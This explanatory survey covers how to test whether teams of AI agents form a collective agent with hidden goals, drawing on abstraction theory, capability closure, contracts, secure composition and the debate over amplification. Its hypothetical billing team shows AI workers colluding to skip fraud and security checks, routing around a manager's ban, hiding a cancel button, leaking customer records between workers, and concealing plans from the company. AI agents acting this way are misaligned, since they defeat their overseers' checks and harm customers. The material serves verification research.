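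Suppose the verifier suspects that the three billing workers share the goal of keeping releases moving, even if that means skipping checks. The single-agent model predicts that they will stop skipping the fraud check if it becomes fast, and start skipping the security scan if it becomes slow. It doesn't have to predict which worker will skip a check. If the verifier blocks the test worker from switching off the scan and the release worker finds another way around it, the single-agent model will have predicted the result without tracking any individual worker.

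### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the method to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high estimate, and the critic tries to make its estimates accurate. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, but together they seem to pursue it.

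In their simplified version, the actor chooses action 0 or 1. The action affects whether the world ends up in state 0 or state 1, and the state affects whether there is a reward. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after each action, and r₀ and r₁ the probabilities of a reward in each state. A perfectly accurate critic gives action a the estimate

q(a) = r₀(1 − s_a) + r₁s_a

Suppose that s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.8. The estimates are then

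- action 0: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24
- action 1: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73

so the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter swaps the rewards for the two states, the critic's estimates become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the four probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction of the pair.

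Testing the parts separately would miss this goal. A critic succeeds by predicting the reward accurately, even when the reward is low. If the experimenter changes the rewards but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor's behaviour doesn't change. A standard method for inferring incentives from a diagram suggests that neither part alone has an incentive to influence the state of the world, but that the pair does, because the state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that the pair could be drawn as a single agent, but they did not explain why this was justified.

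The same thing could happen in the billing team. Suppose one worker predicts how much revenue each customer page design will bring in, and another builds whichever design has the highest prediction. The first aims only to predict accurately, and the second only to follow the predictions. Together they would choose the page that brings in the most money, even if it does so by hiding the cancel button.

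The abstraction does not cover changes to the critic, because the single-agent model leaves the critic out. If somebody froze the critic's estimates, the pair would stop adapting to new rewards and the single-agent model would make wrong predictions. The proof also assumes that the critic is always accurate, even about actions the actor does not take. A real critic learns from experience, so a real pair would match the single-agent model only approximately.

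### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can have the same goal without forming one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to nothing. The pair can therefore settle on either 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, whereas a single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The single-agent model is not a valid abstraction because it excludes an outcome the pair can reach. Similarly, two billing workers might keep using an outdated file format because each expects the other to use it, even though both would prefer the new one.

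The answer changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Each then expects the other to follow if it chooses 1, so both choose 1 and the pair behaves like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reasoning first-mover rationality, and note that different ideas of rationality may matter for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves. If the billing workers are copies of one model and know it, each may be able to predict how the others will respond. A verifier who assumed that they could only react to one another's current behaviour might wrongly conclude that they cannot act as one.

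### Countries as agents

Real groups will rarely match a single-agent model exactly, so a verifier needs to measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution. If country c pollutes at level q_c and the world total is Q, citizen i of that country has utility

U = a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q²

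Here a measures how much a citizen gains from their own country's pollution, b measures how quickly that gain falls off, and d measures how much the citizen suffers from the world's total pollution. These values differ between citizens. The solution to the detailed model is a set of votes in which no citizen can do better by changing only their own vote.

The simple model ignores the citizens and treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, using its own numbers A, B and D. Each country then pollutes at the level

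q_c = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a public campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate each change into new preferences for the five countries, which is the job of ω. The network learned from 1,000 sets of changes, and they tested it on 500 new ones. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution before the change. The table gives the average errors, added up across the five countries:

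| | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule | Median rule | Random-dictator rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of country model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Improvement | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to report honestly. The country then chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Because that total has the same form as one citizen's utility, each country is exactly equivalent to a single agent, and the remaining error comes from estimation.

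No such proof was available for the median rule, but treating countries as agents still worked well. One reason may be that each citizen has a favourite level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. When everybody's preferences have this shape, majority preferences cannot form a cycle like the one in the vote about bug fixes, features and documentation.

Under the random-dictator rule, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The country model did worse than the baseline because the result depends heavily on who is picked, which the model cannot predict. A different single-agent model might still describe such a country, since Jørgensen and colleagues tried only one form of utility function. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism.

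A verifier could use the improvement figure as D, the measure of how much better a goal predicts a group's behaviour, but with a different baseline, because a prediction that nothing will change is easy to beat. For the billing team, the baseline should be a model in which each worker follows its own instructions. Suppose the verifier makes 40 changes to the checks and uses both this model and one with a joint goal to predict how long each release will take. If the instructions model is wrong by five hours on average and the joint-goal model by two, the improvement is 1 − 2/5 = 60%.

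The translation ω also needs limits. Jørgensen and colleagues place few general restrictions on it because they think the right ones depend on the case. But if a verifier can choose a new joint goal after every change, a single-agent model can fit almost anything. The verifier should fix ω before testing and judge it on changes that were not used to choose it, as the simulation did with its 500 new sets.

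### Ruling out a collective agent

Testing groups one at a time takes too long in a large team, so it would help to rule out many groups at once. Proposition 16 in the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues is a first example of a theorem that does this. A decision in the simple model cannot belong to a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- **The models match in both directions.** The simple model agrees with the detailed one under every intervention that ω covers, and each possible setting of a simple mechanism corresponds to at least one setting of the detailed mechanisms.
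- **The summary keeps all the inputs apart.** If the group could see two different things before it acts, the simple model must record them as different.
- **The members' policies are fixed.** Each member whose behaviour makes up the decision follows the same policy, whatever the other mechanisms in the system are.

The proof takes any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the models match, somebody could bring about both settings in the real system. The members' policies are fixed, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way under both settings. The summary keeps different inputs distinct, so the group in the simple model also responds in the same way. No change to the other mechanisms can therefore change the group's policy. A non-trivial agent would have to change its policy at least once, so the group is not one.

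Suppose the company replaced its test, review and release workers with three scripts. One runs every check on a list, one approves any change that passes, and one releases approved code at noon. Making the fraud check slower would not change any script's rule. If the simple model also records everything the scripts receive, together they cannot be a non-trivial agent with the goal of keeping releases moving. The same reasoning applies to any group of such scripts, so nine scripts would not need 511 separate tests.

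The condition about inputs matters because a careless summary can make fixed rules look like a changing policy. For example, a script might hold a release when the fraud check fails but let it through when the spelling check fails, while a verifier records both cases as "a check failed". If fraud failures fall from 90% of all failures one month to 10% in a later month, the share of these releases that the script holds also falls from 90% to 10%. The script would then seem much less strict to the verifier, although its rule is the same.

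Language-model workers generally fall outside the theorem because they adapt in context to what they read. When the manager forbids the test worker to switch off the fraud check, the review worker starts approving changes that bypass the check. The review worker's policy has changed in response to a change in the manager's, which breaks the condition that policies are fixed. Proposition 16 therefore cannot rule out a collective agent, although the group may not be one.

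A verifier could try to make the theorem apply to these workers by treating everything they read as an input. A worker with fixed weights would then have a fixed policy covering every possible text. But the simple model would have to record every difference in those texts, and the result would show only that the workers respond to the same text in the same way. They could still read that the fraud check is slow and work together to avoid it. An unread program, in which workers following simple rules carry out a search through their tickets, could also pass.

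Another difficulty with language-model teams is that the framework's models describe a system after it has settled, but agents that keep adjusting to one another may cycle without ever settling. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest studying a smaller "meta-game", in which each move is a choice between complete policies. They also suggest using the framework to check whether AI systems that are supposed to debate each other are secretly cooperating. They did not test the framework on language-model agents, so we do not yet know how well it would work on a team like the billing workers.

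### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation of departments and employees. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people knew a good deal about conflict and cooperation but had no shared mathematics for them.

Kulveit wants such a theory to meet three requirements. It should describe the group and its members as the same type of object, so a theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not be enough. It should be able to express real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the group gains agency at its members' expense. And it should represent intentions, such as a corporation's goal of making its employees more loyal.

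The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues meets the first requirement, since an agent in the simple model is the same kind of thing as an agent in the detailed one. It also represents goals. But the single agent replaces its members in the simple model, so the framework is less suited to describing a conflict between them. A verifier might care about such conflicts because a billing worker that resists the group's goal could be the easiest place to break the group up, or the member most likely to report it.

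A reader's comment on *Hierarchical Agency* offers a simple test of collective intent, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the only best choice. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each agent's choice can show intent, because the agent may believe that the other would exploit any predictable choice. The pair's joint choice cannot show intent, because some fixed combination of heads and tails is always at least as good as tossing two coins, whatever value the pair gives to the four possible results. If both agents choose heads instead, the pair can have collective intent.

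Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, go further towards a theory of the kind Kulveit wants. They represent both an agent and a group of agents as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes. They treat the outcomes an agent finds likely as the ones it favours, defining its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To combine agents, they multiply the agents' probabilities together, with a weight for each agent, and rescale the results to add up to one. They then ask whether every member expects to be better off under the group's probabilities than under its own.

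Suppose two workers could release the code, add tests or add features. One gives these options probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and the other gives them 80%, 1% and 19%. With equal weights, the group's probabilities are about 90%, 5% and 5%. Each worker's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the group puts more weight on the option they both favour. If the group averaged the probabilities instead, they would be 80%, 10% and 10%, and each worker's expected utility would fall to −0.81.

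Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They compare it to choosing a dictator at random, the rule under which the country model also failed in the voting simulation. They prove the same about multiplying when only two outcomes are possible. If one worker favours a release at 80% and another at 60%, the group ends up at about 71%, which is a loss for the first worker. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can make every member better off, but some sets of agents are too incompatible for any choice of weights to do so.

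These results suggest which groups might hold together because all their members benefit. But Lee and colleagues designed the theory for competing tendencies inside one neural network, and they consider one step of its output at a time. A group can act as one agent even when some of its members would be better off outside it. In the voting simulation, for example, many citizens prefer a different level of pollution from the one their country chooses, but the country still behaves much like a single agent.

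## Working out what the parts can do together

The tests so far start from a suspected group and a suspected goal. A verifier can also start from a list of what each component can do and work out, before the system runs, what the components could do together. This works only if the system's behaviour follows from a description of its parts. A simulation with very simple parts shows how much that description must include.

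### An agent that wants nothing

In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, an agent with no goals of its own and no ability to learn moves around a flat plane. The programmer attaches goal-like "subagents" to it, each with a single preference, such as reaching a certain region or avoiding a certain point. At every step the agent considers ten random moves of equal length, and the subagents rate how good or bad they expect each move to be. The agent then makes the move with the highest rating from any single subagent. A subagent that has reached its goal stops influencing the agent for a while, then gradually regains its influence.

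In one version, three subagents each want to reach a different green circle and a fourth mildly dislikes a red circle. The agent keeps travelling around the triangle of green circles, sometimes in a circuit and sometimes doubling back, although nobody programmed a patrol. Small changes to the subagents lead to quite different paths:

- With a strong enough dislike of the red circle, the agent never reaches the top green circle, even though the subagent that wants to go there is still attached.
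- With a mildly attractive object that travels along with it, the agent zigzags and often returns to a goal it has just reached.
- With a powerful new goal in one corner, the agent neglects the three green circles.

The rule for combining the ratings matters as much as the ratings do. When the author added them up instead of following the strongest, the agent settled in one spot and stayed there. Someone who knew every subagent but not the combining rule could not have predicted whether the agent would patrol or stand still. The billing team's manager also combines its workers' requests, so a verifier needs to know both each worker's goals and how the manager chooses between the requests.

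The author, who was mainly interested in human motivation, calls the project playful and highly speculative and does not claim to have proved anything about psychology. One observation still applies to verification: predicting the agent's preferences at all times requires a model of every subagent, because those preferences shift with the agent's position and with how satisfied each subagent is. A goal such as "reach the top circle" would predict the agent's moves well for a while and then badly.

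The simulation cannot show how an unintended goal arises, because the programmer wrote every goal in it. Unlike language-model components, its subagents also never communicate or change one another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents, one of which splits up a task and assigns the other a subgoal. Each agent on its own can choose only how to pursue a goal, but the pair also chooses some of its goals. As the chain of delegation grows, the original request constrains each new subgoal less. For example, the billing manager might turn "add subscriptions" into "reduce failed payments", a worker might turn that into "retry failed cards", and another worker might store card details for longer than the company wants.

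Miehling and colleagues point out that having another agent monitor subgoals leads back to the same problem. They also say that such system-level abilities do not appear automatically. They argue from psychology, neuroscience and other fields, and report no experiments of their own.

### Capability closure

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a way to calculate some of these combined abilities in advance. It represents each capability, such as "can read customer records", as a point. A rule S → T means that a system with every capability in the set S can obtain every capability in the set T. If S contains three capabilities, having two of them is not enough.

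To find out what a starting set A can lead to, the verifier applies every rule whose preconditions are present, adds the results and repeats:

- C₀ = A
- Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T that has a rule S → T with S ⊆ Cᵢ

The process stops when a round adds nothing new. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so there can be no more of these rounds than there are capabilities. The final set is the closure of A, written cl(A).

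Spera's main illustration is a system that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities and reaches twelve:

| Round | New capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | understand the request, look up the customer's profile | 2 |
| 1 | search flights, search hotels, check visa rules | 5 |
| 2 | find the best price | 6 |
| 3 | book a flight, book a hotel | 8 |
| 4 | issue an itinerary, quote insurance, recommend activities | 11 |
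| 5 | offer a discounted package | 12 |

Finding the best price requires the profile and both searches. The discounted package requires both bookings and the insurance, so it appears only at the end.

The same calculation shows how two harmless components can become dangerous together. Let u₁ and u₂ be two capabilities, let f be a forbidden one, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → f. Then

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
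- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

In the billing team, u₁ might be the database worker's ability to read customer records, and u₂ the documentation worker's ability to publish pages on the public website. The forbidden capability f is publishing customer records. Neither worker can do this alone, but the database worker could put the records in the shared repository and the documentation worker could publish them.

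This failure can occur only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, the verifier could trace any reachable capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. Any component with that starting capability could reach the result alone, so checking the components one by one would be enough.

Spera concludes that safety is "non-compositional", meaning that it does not carry over from the parts to the whole. "Safety" here means only that no forbidden capability is within reach, regardless of what the components intend.

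### One calculation for every group

Adding capabilities to a system never shrinks its closure, so if the whole billing team cannot reach anything forbidden, no smaller group within it can either. One calculation therefore covers all 511 groups, and one would also be enough for a team of a hundred. This argument applies even to workers that adapt to what they read, unlike Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem about fixed policies, as long as the list of capabilities and rules is complete.

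Let n be the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in any rule. Spera shows that computing a closure takes on the order of n + mk steps. The table gives rough costs for a system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions each:

| Check | Order of cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What can this set reach? | n + mk | 21,000 steps |
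| Is this set of five capabilities a smallest unsafe set? | 6(n + mk) | 126,000 steps |
| What could the system safely acquire next? | n(n + mk) | 21 million steps |
| What are all the smallest unsafe sets? | can grow exponentially | may be infeasible |

A smallest unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together lead to something forbidden, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. A group of components is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets, so the company can use the sets to decide which permissions to separate.

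The verifier can do the second check in the table quickly by following the definition. It computes the closure of the five capabilities, then computes it five more times, leaving out a different capability each time. Spera classes this check as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known for it, but the hard task is listing all the smallest unsafe sets. If a forbidden result needs ten ingredients and each ingredient has three tools that can supply it, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of tools to list.

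The three-capability example also contradicts another of Spera's theorems, that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning a new one adds less to a system that already has more. Adding u₂ to an empty system brings one new capability, but adding it to a system that has u₁ brings two, u₂ and f. So a verifier should not assume that a tenth worker will matter less than the second did.

Rules with joint preconditions seem to be common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks, and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them. The share was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. An automatic rule identified the joint preconditions in the first benchmark, and two people checked a tenth of that benchmark's records by hand. A planned repeat on two more benchmarks had no results when the paper was published.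 The records don't come from systems in commercial use, and most joint preconditions are harmless, such as needing a price before booking a hotel. The 42.6% figure suggests how often checking components one by one could miss something, but it doesn't measure how often the miss would be dangerous.

Spera acknowledges that the closure is the same as a standard method of logical inference from the 1970s, and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Existing database methods can therefore update the answer after a small change without starting again, which would help a company that often adds tools. They can also return the sequence of rules that leads to a capability, so that somebody else can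 check the derivation. Spera works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method.

### Contracts between components

A closure shows what components could do if they used every capability they have. Sometimes the verifier can prove that they will not use some of them. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method from computer science for proving a property of a whole system from promises about its parts. Each component has a contract with two clauses, an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as

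⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

which means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. The component meets its contract if every possible run either satisfies G or violates A.

Suppose the billing company wants to prove that no code reaches customers without passing the fraud check. It could use three contracts:

1. The test worker guarantees that the test log shows the true result of every check.
2. The review worker assumes that the log is true, and guarantees to approve only changes that the log shows as having passed the fraud check.
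3. The release worker assumes that approved changes have passed the fraud check, and guarantees to release only approved changes.

The test worker's guarantee satisfies the review worker's assumption, and the guarantees of both workers together satisfy the release worker's assumption. If all three workers keep their contracts, every released change has passed the check. The verifier has to examine each worker only once and doesn't have to simulate the whole team.

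Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two workers edit the same file, and each guarantees valid entries as long as the other writes valid entries. If each worker's entry depends only on what the other wrote earlier, we can prove that all entries will be valid. The file starts out valid, so whichever worker wrote the first invalid entry would have broken its contract. But if each entry depends on what the other worker is writing at the same moment, both could write invalid entries without breaking their contracts, because each guarantee applies only if the other worker's entries are valid.

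The main difficulty is showing that a language model meets its contract. A verifier can sometimes prove that a script does so by analysing its code, but cannot prove this for a model by reading its weights. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. In its example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a separate service reports the limit correctly. A monitor can then track whether the agent has broken its guarantee, its assumption has failed, or neither has happened so far.

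In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan across a whole task. Writing the contract can also go wrong. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of these findings their lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

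### Secure systems that leak when connected

Some security properties can be proved for every part of a system and still fail for the whole. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in systems that handle both secret and public information, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a technical report that McCullough co-wrote, describes an example with two systems, A and B.

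Each system counts the secret messages it sends and receives. After a public "stop" message, it publicly announces whether its count was odd or even. A decides when to send "stop", and B waits to receive it. Suppose an observer who sees only the public messages hears A announce "even". A may have received no secret messages, or it may have received one and sent one. Any number of incoming secrets is compatible with either announcement, so the observer learns nothing about them. The same is true of B.

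When the two systems are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A sends "stop" to B. Every secret message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three and nothing comes in from outside, both announce "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, it counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". More generally, if they exchange c secret messages, and A receives a and B receives b from outside, the counts are c + a and c + b. The announcements differ exactly when a + b is odd, so the observer learns whether the total number of secret messages from outside is odd or even. Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine several small leaks of this kind into a large one.

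The weakness is that a secret message can reach B just before "stop" and change B's announcement, leaving B no time to send a balancing message. A stricter property, restrictiveness, requires a system to respond the same way to a public message whether or not a secret one came just before it. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system.

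*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why the usual methods for combining proofs do not cover such leaks. "Never release unapproved code" is a property of individual runs, because one bad run violates it, but "reveal nothing about the secrets" is a property of the whole set of possible runs. If a system can produce any public output with any secret input, its outputs reveal nothing about the secrets. But if somebody removes every run except those in which the output copies the input, the outputs reveal the secrets completely, even though each remaining run was possible before.

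Whether the whole system keeps a security property that its parts have also depends on how the parts connect. McLean found that several security properties still hold when one system feeds into another, but that fewer hold when the second also feeds back into the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a standard no-leak property, holds for the whole if there is no feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback so that it still holds. The billing team has a lot of feedback, because its workers read and answer one another's notes, tickets and code. Showing that each worker leaks nothing when tested alone would therefore not be enough to rule out covert signals between them.

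### What a group could do and what it is trying to do

One run cannot show whether a group of agents is goal-directed, just as it cannot show whether a system keeps information secret. The adaptation test therefore compares several runs. Ordinary contracts about single runs can rule out particular acts, such as releasing code without a fraud check, but they cannot express the requirement that a group have no unintended goal.

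Closure has a similar limit. It might show that the database and documentation workers could publish customer records, but that would not be evidence that either of them, or the pair, is trying to. A safe closure also doesn't show that a group has no hidden goal. The three workers that keep releases moving by skipping checks need only the abilities to edit tests, approve changes and label releases, and the company granted all three abilities on purpose. The chain of tickets that searches for the most profitable page uses only the abilities to compare numbers, edit lists and change pages. The company could forbid a page without a cancel button, but only if it had thought of that outcome beforehand.

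A closure can limit the harm that any hidden sub-agent could cause and show where to look for one. If publishing customer records requires both the database worker and the documentation worker, only 128 of the 511 groups can do it. The verifier could test those groups first for the goal of publishing the records. Other groups might still have that goal, but they would need help from one or both of these workers.

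The calculation can overstate what a group could do. It pools everything the members have, as if they could always share results, and treats a capability as permanent once the group obtains it. It also leaves out how much skill or luck a step requires. A long list of rules may therefore produce many warnings about combinations that would almost never happen.

A missing rule is more serious, because it can make an unsafe team look safe. The rules for a travel-booking system come from its software, but nobody has a full list of what a language model can do with a given set of tools. A worker might discover that customers can see comments on tickets, which would let it publish records without the documentation worker. In July 2026, a list of rules that assumed OpenAI's agents were isolated would also have been wrong.

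A verifier can partly allow for this by including rules it only suspects. Extra rules can only enlarge a closure, so the verifier can add 200 suspected rules together and run the calculation once. If the team still cannot reach anything forbidden, no combination of those 200 rules would make it unsafe. If it can, the verifier needs 200 calculations to try the rules separately and 19,900 to try every pair. This protects the company only against rules that somebody has suspected.

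## Whether the parts' good conduct carries over to the whole

A list of capabilities leaves out intentions. The billing company might try to account for intentions by choosing each component carefully. If all nine components honestly try to help and report their own mistakes, we might expect the team to do the same. Researchers disputed this inference in 2018, before large teams of capable agents existed, and a verifier would have to settle the points they raised before relying on it.

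### Good people running a machine they do not understand

The dispute was about Paul Christiano's plans for amplification. In the version under discussion, each copy of the weaker agent worked for at most a day and passed its results to other copies, and no copy had a view of the whole. Yudkowsky argued against it in roughly four steps:

1. **The whole can have properties that the parts lack.** In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows only English follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. Searle used the example to argue that such a system understands nothing. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that the room can understand Chinese although the person inside does not.
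2. **Good intentions work through understanding.** If the room orders dinner, the person inside has no say in the dish, because they cannot tell which characters refer to food. Allowing them to break the rules for a good reason would not help, because they could not tell when they had one.
3. **Some tasks require understanding that no member has.** Yudkowsky's example was the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. If a group of such copies invented the method, he thought, they would have to be running a program that none of them understood.
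4. **Nothing then connects the members' intentions to the result.** They could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or for harm.

This is the unread program again, with the added point that choosing honest workers does not prevent it.

Christiano accepted the first step and said that his case had never rested on good parts making a good whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. An optimisation pressure is any process that searches for or selects whatever scores well by some standard, such as training that rewards code for passing tests. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. The plan only starts from the agents' good conduct, and somebody has to show separately that the way of combining them is safe.

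Both men therefore agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together. They also agreed that amplification can do no better than giving the original agent unlimited time to think, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model. AlphaGo trains a network to predict the results of a long search, then searches again with the improved network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go decide who has won, which keeps the process aimed at winning. He imagined a network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to produce the first one's later moves immediately. Without an outside score, the play would stop improving at whatever point the network's own evaluations settled. Christiano replied that people, even working for short periods, would eventually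 settle on good enough answers.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed on an empirical question, whether people or machines can divide difficult thinking into small pieces without some of the pieces adding up to harmful optimisation. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of slightly below-average people, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. Christiano expected amplification to manage tasks that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them by experiment.

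Today's components hold knowledge of far more than arithmetic, so the third step of Yudkowsky's argument applies to fewer tasks than it once did. His second step is less affected, because a billing worker that compares two numbers on a ticket may hold a great deal of mathematical knowledge and still have no information about what the comparison is for.

They also disagreed about the members themselves. Christiano wanted to train them to imitate people, and Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a good person would be good too. An imitation exactly like Christiano but slightly less clever would probably also be safe. But if we knew only that a human judge could not tell the imitation from the original, it might differ in any way the judge could not detect. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic, and planned to rely on oversight to show that a component does its job and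 nothing else.

### Two ways a well-meaning group can fail

Christiano wanted each member to be corrigible, meaning disposed to help its overseers notice and correct its mistakes. He expected many corrigible copies of himself to work together corrigibly, but he named two ways they might not and said there could be others.

One is selection among patterns that spread through the group, such as the billing team's warning about the old checkout module. Over many rounds, the group may come to favour whichever patterns are most readily copied, and one of these could in time become a capable planner with its own aims. The danger grows with group size and the number of rounds. In idealised versions of amplification, with practically unlimited copies, this selection could be stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

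Harmless steps can also combine into harmful optimisation. In Christiano's example, one member asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks another member which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound reasonable and both answers are honest, but the result is a system that pursues a guess about the user's values as if it were certain.

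Suppose the billing manager asks one worker what the company wants from the cancellation page, and the worker answers "as few cancellations as possible". This guess has an 80% chance of being right. The manager could then choose between a page that hides the cancel button, a page that shows it clearly, and asking the company first, which costs one point in delay. The values below are invented for illustration:

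| Option | Value if the guess is right | Value if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the button | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Show the button | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then choose the better page | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

A worker asked which option best achieves "as few cancellations as possible" will look only at the first column and hide the button. Christiano recommended that the second question instead be what the worker should do, given that this is the best guess about what the user wants. A worker answering that question has a reason to use the last column, and so to ask the company first.

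Allowing for uncertainty is not enough. If the company would object to the hidden button, a plan to reduce cancellations works better if the company does not find out about it. A worker reasoning backwards from its goal may therefore arrive at a step such as preventing an employee from stopping the release. A corrigible worker has to recognise that step as bad. Christiano thought that asking for the best behaviour according to a set of values would never reliably produce corrigibility, even if the values were described very well.

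He believed that making the group harder to corrupt would probably deal with spreading patterns, though he lacked the tools to analyse them. He thought that dealing with harmful optimisation that arises from innocent steps would take more than good sense. Whoever divides up the work has to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he considered working this out an important unsolved theoretical problem. Besides testing the workers, a verifier can at least read the questions they send one another. In the billing team, a ticket would deserve a closer look if it asked for the most effective means to a stated end and its answer went straight into the live site.

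### Dividing a question until it cannot carry an attack

Suppose an agent turns against its group by chance on one day in a million. If three copies vote and their failures are independent, a majority will fail on only about three days in a trillion. Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification. But a member can also stop cooperating because of something it reads, and an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will probably persuade the other two. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is his name for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

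Christiano proposed dividing every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent, and k₀ the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can divide further. If k₀ is less than k_A, the group can break any larger question into pieces below k_A, which are safe by definition. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Building a larger group out of such groups raises this minimum complexity again, and Christiano hoped to continue until no attack was simple enough for anyone to find.

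His proposed procedure for dividing questions is called meta-execution. Agents exchange messages, each of which is a short text with pointers to other messages or agents. An agent can see a pointer but not what it points to. It can only follow a pointer, start a new agent, send an agent a message, or reply and stop. For example, an agent might receive a list described only as "first element [A], remaining elements [B]" and ask another agent to sort [B], without reading either part. Every pointer followed and every message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and an agent that asks for help must give the helper some of its own budget.

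No agent can change an existing message, so an agent that needs a different one has to write a new one. Christiano chose this rule because an agent altering a shared object would need to know what all the others were using it for. The billing team's notes file and code repository both break this rule.

One of his test cases was an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, three copies could each read one of the words, while others combined the meanings using pointers. The group could then work out what the phrase means without any copy seeing all of it. An attacker would have to get some copy to produce the phrase itself, and the copies could make this harder by varying their wording at random.

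### Measuring whether the pieces are simpler

To show that the pieces are simpler than the whole, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined drawing questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods and defined

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that the mixture produces question Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Half of the time, the mixture draws some question and then picks one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it.

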